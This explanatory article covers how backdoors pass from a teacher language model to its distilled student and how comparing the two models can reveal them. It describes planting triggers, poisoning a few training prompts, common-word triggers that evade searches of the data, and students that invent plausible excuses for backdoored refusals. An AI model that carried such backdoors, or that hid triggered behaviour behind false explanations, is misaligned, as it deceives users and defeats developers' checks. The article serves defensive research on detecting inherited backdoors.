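# Comparing a distilled model with its teacher on possible triggers to find inherited backdoors

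## Distillation, backdoors and differential testing

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of another, the *teacher*. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large one. The student can also pick up unwanted behaviour, such as a *backdoor* that somebody has planted in the teacher. A backdoor appears when the input contains a particular *trigger* and rarely otherwise. One way to look for it is to run both models on the same inputs, some of which might contain the trigger, and compare their outputs.

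Suppose a developer wants a chat assistant small enough to run on a phone. They download a teacher model with three billion parameters from a public repository, collect 3,000 prompts, have the teacher answer them, and train a model a sixth of its size on the answers. The smaller model does reasonably well on ordinary benchmarks, but the developer doesn't know who trained the teacher or on what data, and wants to know whether the smaller model inherited any hidden behavior along with the useful skills. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, note that practitioners usually take their teachers from third-party repositories such as Hugging Face, where a file can pass the security scan without anyone having examined how the model behaves. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, study nearly the same case and add that if an attacker can influence the sources of some prompts,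 the trigger may be in the training data as well as in the teacher.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. A developer can train the student on the text the teacher writes, on the probabilities the teacher computes at each position, or both.

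*Sequence distillation* trains the student only on text that the teacher writes. Kim and Rush (2016) introduced it for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a teacher, had it translate every sentence in the training set, and then trained the student on those translations. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. Because the method needs only the teacher's answers, it works even on a model that the developer can reach only through a paid interface. However, the student sees very little of what the teacher might have written. The one translation that Kim and Rush kept for each sentence accounted on average for 1.3% of the teacher's probability in one language pair and 2.3% in another. A behaviour that the teacher shows once in ten thousand answers will probably be missing from a set of 3,000.

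*Logit distillation* trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The idea goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who worked with classifiers. They pointed out that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry information too: an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. The standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, combines the two sources. At one position in a response it is

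$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\bigl[-\log p_S(y)\bigr] \;+\; \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_T^{\tau}\,\|\,p_S^{\tau}\bigr),$$

where

$$p^{\tau}(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/\tau)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_T^{\tau}\,\|\,p_S^{\tau}\bigr)=\sum_{v}p_T^{\tau}(v)\,\log\frac{p_T^{\tau}(v)}{p_S^{\tau}(v)}.$$

The subscripts $T$ and $S$ stand for teacher and student. The next token in the training text is $y$, and $p_S(y)$ is the probability the student gives it, given the prompt and the response so far. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives $y$ a low probability. In the second line, $z_v$ is a model's logit for token $v$, and the sums run over the whole vocabulary. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. It is zero when they are identical and grows when the student gives little probability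 to tokens that the teacher gives a high probability. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the terms. With $\alpha = 0$ and text from the teacher, the loss reduces to that of sequence distillation.

The temperature $\tau$ flattens both distributions before the comparison. If the teacher's logits for three tokens are 6, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 98%, 1.8% and 0.2% at $\tau = 1$, and about 84%, 11% and 4% at $\tau = 2$. So the student gets a much clearer signal about tokens the teacher almost never writes, which might include the first word of a refusal. Raising the temperature also shrinks the KL term's corrections roughly in proportion to $1/\tau^2$. The factor $\tau^2$ in the loss compensates for this. Sumit and colleagues weighted the two terms equally and used a temperature of 2.

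Hinton and colleagues distilled a network that recognises handwritten digits, but removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected one number, its bias against answering "3". It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits. Recognising digits is very different from answering chat prompts, but the result shows that a student can acquire a response to inputs its training never included. The developer may therefore not be able to rule out an inherited backdoor by searching the 3,000 prompts for odd strings.

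Both methods normally train the student on text that somebody else wrote. In use, the student has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike any it saw in training. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) developed *on-policy distillation* for this reason, in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*. The student writes the response, and the method uses the teacher's probabilities on that response to correct the student. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares the older approach to watching a grandmaster play chess, and the newer one to having a teacher grade each of your own moves. A common version of the loss adds up $\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)$ over the positions in the student's own text. The order of the two models is now reversed, so the loss penalizes the student for putting probability where the teacher puts little. Agarwal and colleagues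 tried both orders, and mixtures of them, and found that the best choice depends on the task.

Some versions of on-policy distillation save computation by using only the tokens the student already ranks highest. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the top 16, so training does not directly raise the probability of a token that the teacher favours but the student ranks below 16th. If the teacher's hidden behaviour begins with such a token, this training would have trouble passing the behaviour on directly, at least until something else raised the token's rank in the student.

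On-policy distillation is now routine. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have used it. It does not require a large laboratory. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes adding it to Miles, a framework for training models, and testing it on one machine with eight GPUs. In that test, the student picked up the teacher's shorter style of reasoning without being rewarded for it.

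### What counts as a backdoor

Sumit and colleagues use a deliberately harmless backdoor triggered by the string "tq". The model will normally suggest a name for a cat when asked, but if the request ends with "tq", it replies "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." This refusal is the *target behaviour*, meaning whatever the backdoor makes the model do. A trigger can be a word, phrase, pattern or other condition in the input. In one extension, they used a bland sentence about the regulatory climate.

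Wang and Zhao give a formal definition for classifiers. On ordinary inputs, the model should give the correct label with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and on inputs with the trigger, it should give the attacker's label with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small. They also require that an untampered model seldom respond to the trigger in that way. Some inputs mislead almost any model. If untampered models also refused whenever a request ended in "tq", the developer could not treat a refusal as evidence of tampering.

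The *firing rate* is the share of responses that show the target behaviour under a given kind of input. If a tester adds "tq" to the end of 100 ordinary requests and gets 97 refusals, the firing rate is 97%. Because "tq" is the true trigger, this is also the *attack success rate*. Suppose the same requests produce one refusal when sent unchanged and 60 when sent with "zx" at the end. The resulting rates, 1% and 60%, are both *false trigger rates* because neither set of inputs contains the trigger. A false trigger rate means little unless one knows which inputs produced it. Here, the 60% would suggest that the model has learned to refuse after almost any odd ending. A *control string* is a string like "zx" that is similar to the suspected trigger but not thought to be one. The model's *selectivity* is the firing rate with the suspected trigger minus the mean rate with several control strings.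 Yang and colleagues (2021) had earlier introduced a narrower "false triggered rate", which, as Sumit and colleagues explain, counts how often fragments of a longer trigger set off the backdoor.

These rates depend on a rule for recognising the target behaviour. Sumit and colleagues counted a response only if it began with the exact refusal. That rule needs no judgement and applies the same way to every model, but it misses a student that has learned to refuse in different words.

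Unlike this tester, the developer in the opening case does not know the trigger and may not know the target behaviour either. The developer has only a list of *trigger candidates*, input features that might be the trigger, and does not know the correct response to each prompt. Software engineers had a similar problem long before language models.

### Testing without an answer key

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL tested C compilers, which translate C source code into something a machine can run. The engineers could generate millions of test programs, but they had no "oracle", an independent source of right answers, and nobody could work out by hand what each program should print. So they gave the same test program to several compilers and compared the results. A person needed to look only when one compiler disagreed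 with the others. The method exposed new bugs every day DIGITAL used it, most of them in the other companies' compilers used for comparison.

A mismatch may not be a bug. McKeeman points out that two compilers can differ and both be right, since the C standard leaves some operations undefined. His team reran each suspicious test program with extra checks and discarded those that had performed undefined operations. They then automatically shortened the remaining programs, typically 500 to 600 lines long, to a few lines that still produced the mismatch. Differential testing is also useful when a new program replaces an old one and is supposed to behave identically. A student model is in roughly this position relative to its teacher. The method flags every new result that differs from the old one, even if the old one was wrong. It has since become ordinary engineering practice. *Perception and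 Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, examines its use at Google, where engineers run the same input through two versions of a program.

No general procedure is guaranteed to find an input on which two programs differ. The problem is undecidable, as *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes, so any practical search must be incomplete. Language models also have too many possible inputs to test every one. One of the student models that Sumit and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which allows almost 69 billion two-token strings.

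Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, brought differential testing to neural networks. Their reasoning was that if one self-driving system steers left and the others steer right on the same image, one of them is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the image to know that. Their program also searched for such images. Starting from an input $x$ that all the networks put in the same class $c$, it altered $x$ step by step to increase

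$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1\,F_j(x)[c],$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, $j$ is one network picked at random, and $\lambda_1$ sets how hard the search pushes that network away from the rest. A second term rewarded inputs that activated neurons no earlier test had reached. Across fifteen networks the search turned up thousands of errors, among them a driving network that turned correctly on one image and into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy.

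Pei and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot find a mistake that every network makes, because it produces no mismatch. They did not think this a serious problem in practice, because different teams usually build and train their networks independently. But a student is trained to agree with its teacher, and a backdoor that it copies faithfully produces no mismatch. Their measurements also show that the method works less well on similar networks. When they compared two digit recognisers whose training sets differed by a single image, the search had found no mismatch after 1,000 steps, whereas with 10,000 images different it needed about 257 steps on average.

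They got better results when one of the networks was known to be clean. They trained one digit recogniser on good data and another on data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. They then searched for inputs that the first classified as 9 and the second as 1, and looked for the training images closest to those inputs. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

### Two neighbouring questions

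Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, present a method for detecting whether a student was distilled from a given teacher, which concerns companies that suspect others of copying their models. Given a student's weights and query access to several possible teachers, the method generates artificial inputs, measures how closely the student's outputs match each teacher's, and picks the closest teacher. In tests on image classifiers and image generators, it beat the best earlier methods by wide margins. It would not help the developer in the opening case find an inherited backdoor, because the developer already knows which teacher the student came from, and close general agreement between the two models would not show what either does on "tq".

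Removing a backdoor means changing the model until the trigger stops working, whereas a comparison leaves both models as they are. Sumit and colleagues cite Yoshida and Fujino (2020) and Yige Li and colleagues (2021), who proposed distillation as a way to remove backdoors. Distillation does not remove them reliably. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found that students trained by logit distillation refused up to 85.5% of the time when the trigger was present, even though they had seen no backdoor examples.

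## When a backdoor passes from teacher to student

Those students must have learned to refuse from the teacher's probabilities. A backdoor has *transferred* when the student shows the target behaviour much more often with the trigger than with control strings, and a student trained the same way on a clean teacher does not. The second condition matters because a student can also learn a backdoor from poisoned data without any teacher, which Sumit and colleagues tested separately, and because some words make even untampered models more likely to give a particular answer. Published experiments usually report how often the backdoor fires with the trigger and on ordinary inputs, but only some include a student with a clean teacher.

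Suppose a teacher refuses any request that ends with "tq". If 30 of the developer's 3,000 prompts end that way, the teacher writes about 30 refusals, and the student learns from them. If none do, the teacher's answers look ordinary, but the backdoor may still affect its probabilities. If the trigger is several words long, one of those words alone might raise the chance of "I'm sorry" from 0.1% to 1%. The teacher would still nearly always answer normally, so sequence distillation would pass on very little, whereas logit distillation would train the student to copy the increase. Planting a backdoor also changes the teacher's weights, which can slightly alter its outputs on prompts unrelated to the trigger. A student that started from the same weights as the teacher may acquire the backdoor by imitating those small changes.

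### Rare triggers

Backdoors often fail to transfer when their triggers seldom appear in ordinary text. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used six backdoored versions of the chat model Llama 2, built by other researchers, that were all more likely to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The triggers included an invented word and the phrase "Current year: 2024". They distilled each teacher into a clean Llama 2 model, using the teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. They then tried 300 harmful requests with and without the trigger.

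The teachers complied with between 10.3% and 93.3% of the triggered requests, and the students with between 0.7% and 5.7%. In three of the students, the trigger made no difference or lowered the rate. In the other three, it raised the rate by at most three percentage points, or nine answers out of 300. The trigger words appeared in at most about 1% of the Alpaca instructions, so De Muri and colleagues concluded that the students had almost no chance to learn how the teachers reacted to them. The teachers' backdoors may also have been too weak to pass on, since five of the six teachers complied with fewer than 40% of the triggered requests. But the sixth complied with 93.3%, and its student with only 2.0%.

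### Triggers made of common words

The result changed when De Muri and colleagues planted backdoors whose triggers combined several common words. Each word appeared often in the training prompts, but the full combination rarely did. The table gives firing rates for two target behaviours. Each cell shows the rate with the trigger, then the rate without it.

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers: teacher | Harmful answers: student | French answers: teacher | French answers: student |
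|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 98.4% / 4.3% | 63.3% / 45.3% | 82.9% / 2.8% | 49.7% / 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 96.3% / 3.1% | 25.3% / 5.1% | 89.8% / 4.1% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 98.1% / 4.0% | 20.7% / 21.1% | 89.8% / 4.1% | 68.6% / 3.3% |

The Mistral student gave harmful answers about a fifth of the time with or without the trigger, so this backdoor did not transfer, though a rate of 20.7% might look alarming on its own. The Qwen student did respond to the trigger, but it also complied with 45.3% of the requests without it. Some of that compliance may be unrelated to the backdoor, because in separate tests on Llama 3, students with a clean teacher complied with about 10% of harmful requests, or about 20% if they had trained on math problems.

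French is a cleaner test because the Llama 3 students with a clean teacher almost never switched to it. All three students in the table answered in French at least about half the time with the trigger, and at most 3.3% of the time without it. The highest rate came from the Mistral student, whose developer is different from Llama 2's. Evidently the teacher and student don't need to share a base model for this kind of transfer.

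To find out what had passed the backdoor to the student, the team removed every Alpaca example that contained any of the trigger's words, then gradually put them back. The more they put back, the better the trigger worked on the student, and most of the effect came from prompts with just one of the words. Their explanation is that a single word raises the teacher's probability of the target behaviour, though too little to show in its answers. Searching the prompts for the complete trigger might therefore find nothing, even when those prompts can pass on the backdoor.

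The developer's training settings also affect how often the backdoor fires in the student. In one Llama 3 pair, a student trained at the team's usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) complied with 23.9% of triggered harmful requests. With the same teacher and data but a learning rate 2.5 times as high, the student complied with 59.6%. The higher rate also lowered the student's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 60% to 51%. How often a backdoor fires in one student is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fire in another student of the same teacher.

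### Learning from text or from probabilities

Mansurov and colleagues compared sequence and logit distillation. They planted a fixed refusal sentence in a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher, and distilled each into two students, one of the same size and one smaller. Both methods used the same 3,000 prompts from Dolly, a public set of questions and instructions. In logit distillation, the student matched the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. A parallel set of students trained on number sequences instead.

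Across four triggers and both kinds of data, students trained by sequence distillation refused 1.7% of triggered requests, slightly less than the original models' 2.2%. Students trained by logit distillation refused 20.5%. Logit distillation transferred the backdoor most strongly on the Dolly prompts, where students refused 19.0% to 85.5% of triggered requests when the trigger was a set of common words, and 6.5% to 46.0% when it was an invented word or a five-digit number.

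The 46% is hard to reconcile with the six failures on rare triggers. Mansurov and colleagues describe those earlier tests as sequence distillation, which would explain the difference, but De Muri and colleagues state that they used logit distillation. Both teams used the same invented word as a trigger. It set off De Muri's student 0.7% of the time, and the logit-distilled students that Mansurov's team trained on Dolly between 11.0% and 41.5% of the time. One likely reason is that Mansurov's teachers responded to the word at least 98.5% of the time, while De Muri's responded only 23.3% of the time. It may also be easier to teach a student a polite refusal than to overcome its training against harmful answers. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, so the individual rates are uncertain, but a rare trigger clearly can transfer.

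Sequence distillation may still have passed on part of the backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to the planted sentence after a triggered prompt. For the larger Gemma student, the typical figure was about 4% per token before training. After training on Dolly, it was 25% with sequence distillation and 56% with logit distillation. The sequence-distilled student refused no more often than the original model. Without a student distilled from a clean teacher for comparison, it is hard to know whether the backdoor or just the new training text caused the increase.

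The students almost never used the planted sentence. A search for its exact words gave 0.0% for every student, including one that refused 85.5% of the time according to a language model acting as judge. The judge agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 50 responses. Some students made up a reason for refusing. One said the trigger word was not valid SQL, the database language the prompt had asked for. The larger Qwen students blamed the trigger in this way, which looks a lot like sensible error checking, in 14 of the 60 refusals the team examined.

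Other hidden properties pass through text more easily than backdoors do. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and had them answer the unrelated Dolly prompts. After training on those answers, the smaller Qwen model's score on the science test rose from 50.0% to 57.3%. With answers from a clean teacher, it fell slightly, to 49.2%. The researchers suggest that this kind of knowledge affects the teacher's outputs in many places, while a backdoor affects them mainly where the trigger appears.

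### A few triggered prompts

A student needs very few triggered prompts to inherit a backdoor if the teacher corrects the student's output as it writes. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in four teachers and mixed a few triggered prompts into a set of about 10,000. The students were given the prompts without any planted answers. When 0.5% of the prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, the students complied with 31.7% to 71.7% of triggered harmful requests. At 2%, the highest rate was 89.2%. Other target behaviours also transferred. At 2%, students labelled positive film reviews as negative over 90% of the time and answered like a pirate 69% to 77% of the time.

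Fu and colleagues then compared four training methods on one teacher-student pair. Each method used the same number of training steps, and 2% of the prompts contained a trigger. The figures after the ± signs show how much results varied between runs.

| Method | Harmful answers with trigger | Harmful answers without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% ± 8.8 | 15.8% ± 13.8 |
| Logit distillation | 61.7% ± 7.6 | 8.3% ± 2.9 |
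| Sequence distillation | 56.7% ± 10.4 | 6.7% ± 2.9 |
| On-policy loss on the teacher's text | 53.3% ± 2.9 | 16.7% ± 12.6 |

In the last row, the student trained with the same loss as in on-policy distillation, but on fixed text from the teacher. The much lower rate suggests that training on the student's own writing made the difference. Sequence distillation also produced far higher rates here than the near-zero ones Mansurov and colleagues found, almost certainly because the training set now included triggered prompts and the teacher's answers to them openly showed the target behaviour. A developer could in principle catch this by reading the answers.

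On-policy distillation gives the developer fewer signs of a backdoor to catch, because the teacher's probabilities on harmless text can be enough to transfer it. Fu and colleagues deleted every harmful answer the students wrote and trained only on the rest. The backdoor still transferred, and did so more strongly as the share of triggered prompts rose. Transfer therefore doesn't require the teacher's probabilities to reinforce harmful answers that the student writes by chance.

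To test this explanation, the team used pairs of prompts that differed only in the trigger, such as "atlas" in one and "map" in the other. At each position, they averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for the two prompts, rescaled the result so that the probabilities added up to one, and trained the student on it for both prompts. This removed only the difference between the teacher's two distributions. The gap between the student's firing rates with and without the trigger fell to nearly zero. In another version, they kept the differences but swapped them in half of the pairs, so that the trigger no longer shifted the probabilities in a consistent direction. This also weakened the backdoor and in some cases reversed it.

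A short calculation by Fu and colleagues shows how such differences act on the student. Let $q_{\text{trig}}(v)$ and $q_{\text{clean}}(v)$ be the teacher's probabilities for token $v$ after the same partial response, with and without the trigger, and let

$$\delta(v)=\log\frac{q_{\text{trig}}(v)}{q_{\text{clean}}(v)}.$$

This is positive when the trigger makes $v$ more likely. Let $p(v)$ be the student's probability for $v$ and $z_v$ its logit. Using the teacher's triggered distribution instead of its clean one changes the slope of the on-policy loss by

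$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}\bigr)=-\,p(v)\Bigl[\delta(v)-\sum_u p(u)\,\delta(u)\Bigr].$$

Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss, so it raises the student's logit for any token that the trigger makes more likely than average. The increase is larger when the student already gives that token a reasonable probability.

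Suppose the trigger raises the teacher's probability for "Sorry" from 1% to 90% and leaves the proportions among all other tokens unchanged. If the student gives "Sorry" a probability of 1%, the push toward it is about 0.07. If the student gives it 20%, the push is about 1.09, or 16 times as strong. So a student that has begun to pick up the behaviour should learn it faster for a while.

The team's defence makes a similar comparison during training. It replaces less common words in a prompt with synonyms and computes the teacher's probabilities for both versions. Where these differ by more than a set threshold, the student trains on the probabilities for the rewritten prompt. In one teacher-student pair, this cut harmful answers to triggered requests from 89.2% to 15.0%. Stricter thresholds made the student somewhat less capable. It scored 59.8% on MMLU at the setting the team chose, compared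 with 64.3% at the loosest setting, where the backdoor's firing rate was still 40%. The team designed the defence for triggers that are uncommon words. For these, the comparison also serves as a rough trigger test that uses only the teacher.

### Traces in unrelated outputs

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data. They called this *subliminal learning*. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeats the experiment with cats and adds a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The student of the cat-loving teacher chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 2.9% for the control and 3.1% for the original model.

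The effect mostly requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activations in a particular direction, which very slightly changes the numbers it writes. When the student trains on those numbers, the easiest way to match them is to shift its own activations in the same direction. If the student started from the same model, that direction also corresponds to loving cats, but in a different model it probably corresponds to something else. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared.

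A backdoor can be passed on in this way, but less easily than a simple preference, because the student has to learn both the behaviour and when to show it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. The teacher then continued 200,000 short number sequences, and the team kept the roughly 90,000 answers most characteristic of it. The students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities for digits and separators only, so their training targets included no names or French words. On average, they then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, and never on prompts with a male name or no name. Names that the teacher had not seen in its own training triggered French nearly as often, on 20.2% of prompts.

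Small changes in the set-up made a large difference. Dubiński and colleagues trained their students with low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They put the adapters only on the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate words to each other, and acknowledge that this isn't standard practice. With adapters of the same rank on all layers, the share of answers in French never exceeded 1%. Across the three main runs, the share varied from 15.0% to 38.8%. A student trained only on the numbers, without the probabilities, needed 4.5 million sequences, and its share reached 17.0% shortly before the end of training, then fell to 8.5%.

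Others have found the effect fragile even for simple traits. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found that the usual method, in which an instruction gives the teacher its bias, worked in only one of the four models they tried. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. Blank and colleagues saw the effect only with low-rank training, not when they trained all the weights. Mansurov and colleagues did train all the weights, and one of their Gemma students refused 35.0% of triggered requests after logit distillation on number sequences. But their trigger was a number, so the data was not really unrelated to it.

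When the teacher and student have different bases, the evidence points to no transfer, though it comes from traits and skills, not backdoors. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated instructions. A student from the same base improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% on letter counting, while a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family stayed at 9.5%, about where it had started. Nemotron was able to learn the skill, since direct training raised it to 80.9%.

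### Earlier work on classifiers

Some of these patterns had already appeared in image classifiers. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied distillation when a developer has the teacher but none of its training data and must train the student on substitute images. They planted ten kinds of backdoor in teachers. Distillation on 10,000 ordinary clean images passed on none of them. Each of three methods that used substitute images passed on between three and eight, with attack success rates above 90%.

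Two of those methods generate images by searching for inputs $x$ on which the teacher $T$ and the student $S$ disagree most:

$$\max_{x}\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\bigr).$$

This is close to what *DeepXplore* does to find errors. The student starts without the backdoor, so the two models disagree sharply on images containing the trigger. The search can therefore find something like the trigger by chance and add it to the training data, where the student learns to agree with the teacher on it. The third method used patches cut from a single ordinary photograph. Some backdoors still transferred even though the teacher wasn't used to make the patches, so its probabilities on images without a trigger must have been enough to transfer them.

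Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, trained backdoored teachers to classify text such as film reviews and news stories, then distilled them on clean data. Triggers they chose to survive distillation worked on the students between 60% and nearly 100% of the time. The success rate of more ordinary triggers fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the student. However, the chosen words also affected students of clean teachers, because they were already associated with the answer the attacker wanted. Some of the high rates therefore reflect an ordinary weakness of classifiers rather than an inherited backdoor.

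### Where a tester should expect transfer

The developer in the opening case used sequence distillation. If no prompt contained the trigger, the student probably inherited little of the backdoor. If an attacker got even 60 triggered prompts into the set of 3,000, the student may well have inherited it. The risk would also be higher if the developer had trained on the teacher's probabilities.

| Training conditions | Should a tester expect transfer? | Evidence |
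|---|---|---|
| Sequence distillation, no triggered prompts | Unlikely | At most 5.5% refusals with the trigger, about the same as the original models (Mansurov and colleagues) |
| Sequence distillation, some triggered prompts | Likely, and the teacher's answers should show it | 56.7% with 2% of prompts triggered (Fu and colleagues) |
| Logit distillation, the trigger's words common in the prompts but rarely together | Likely | 50% to 69% for French answers (De Muri and colleagues); 19% to 85.5% for refusals (Mansurov and colleagues) |
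| Logit distillation, rare trigger missing from the prompts | Uncertain | Under 6% in one set of tests (De Muri and colleagues), 6.5% to 46% in another (Mansurov and colleagues) |
| On-policy distillation, a few triggered prompts | Very likely | 31.7% to 71.7% with 0.5% of prompts triggered, up to 89.2% with 2% (Fu and colleagues) |
| Unrelated data, same base model | Possible, but sensitive to the training set-up | With the teacher's probabilities, 23.5% on average when adapters covered only the attention layers, at most 1% when adapters of the same rank covered all layers (Dubiński and colleagues) |
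| Unrelated data, different base models | Unlikely | No transfer of a letter-counting skill; backdoors not tested (Dubiński and colleagues) |
| Substitute or generated images in place of the original training data | Likely for many triggers | Three to eight of ten backdoors, depending on the method (Hong and colleagues) |

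## What agreement and disagreement between the two models show

Suppose the developer in the opening case adds "tq" to a request and sends it to both models. The teacher answers as usual, but the student refuses. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The student learned from the teacher.
2. It should therefore respond as the teacher does.
3. It responded differently to this request.
4. So a backdoor is at work.

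The converse is just as tempting: if the two models respond in the same way, there is no backdoor. Neither argument holds up.

### When the models differ

The student's behaviour comes partly from the teacher and partly from its own pretraining and the training data. The teacher's contribution can be small. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reports results from training over 4,000 image, audio and small language models, some of them with a dummy teacher that gave every possible answer the same probability. These students often improved most in accuracy and loss, so a student's good test scores don't show that it has copied its teacher's behaviour.

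A distilled model is also unlikely to match its teacher perfectly. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled Qwen and Llama students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On math problems, they found no significant link between how well a student did and how often it gave the same answer as its teacher. Students that did well also did not always follow the teacher's reasoning. Most students are smaller than their teachers, but this only partly explains the differences. In the experiments in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), teacher and student had the same architecture, and their agreement was still always below 100%. If two models give different answers to 5% of ordinary prompts, a test with 1,000 such prompts will find about 50 differences even if neither model has a backdoor.

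The difference may also be due to chance. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can get an answer one time and a refusal the next. If two models behave identically and each refuses a certain request 10% of the time, there is still an 18% chance that one will refuse and the other answer if each model is given the request once.

Software testers check whether a disagreement happened by chance by repeating the test. *Chai* (2026) describes a system that looks for security flaws by comparing cryptographic libraries. It resubmits each input on which the libraries disagree, then shortens the input much as McKeeman's team shortened test programs. A single repeat is not enough for language models, whose outputs can vary even when the input is the same, so the tester has to compare rates over many responses. But the tester can shorten a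 candidate trigger in the same way.

Even a stable difference doesn't show which model is at fault. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out this basic limitation of differential testing. If the student refuses and the teacher answers, the student may have a backdoor, or odd strings may confuse it more easily. If the teacher refuses and the student answers, the teacher may well have a backdoor, and the difference would suggest that the student didn't inherit it.

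### When the models agree

The argument from agreement works only if a backdoor in one model would make it respond differently from the other. This requires the other model to be clean or to have a different backdoor.

Some detection methods get close to meeting this condition by using models with separate origins. In *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the user gives the same training task to two independent companies, then searches for inputs on which the resulting models differ. The paper lists three possibilities: both models are clean, both have backdoors, or only one does. Two independent companies are unlikely to plant the same backdoor by coincidence, but a student model isn't independent of its teacher.

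Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much of one model's error another can expose by disagreeing. They had pairs of language models judge the same claims. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the rates at which the two models accept false claims, and $p_{12}$ the rate at which both accept the same false claim. Of the errors made by the more accurate model, the other exposes a share of

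$$1-\frac{p_{12}}{\min(p_1,p_2)}.$$

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of the false claims, and the models disagree on 90% of the more accurate model's errors. If the less accurate model makes all the same errors and some others, both accept 5%, and the models disagree on none of the more accurate model's errors.

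The same calculation works for refusals. If the teacher refuses 98% of triggered requests and the student refuses 95%, at least 93% of the requests must get a refusal from both, because 98 + 95 − 100 = 93. The teacher therefore answers at most two of every 95 requests that the student refuses, so someone who looks only for disagreements would see at most about 2% of the student's refusals.

Related models also share ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree on a third of the questions they both got wrong. Two Llama models, one built on the other, agreed on 97% of them. Distillation may make this worse. Where Mason-Williams and colleagues found clear transfer from the teacher, agreement often rose more on the teacher's wrong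 answers than on its right ones.

Pairs of contradictory claims can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about pairs in which exactly one claim must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they agree with each other, but both must be wrong about one of the claims.

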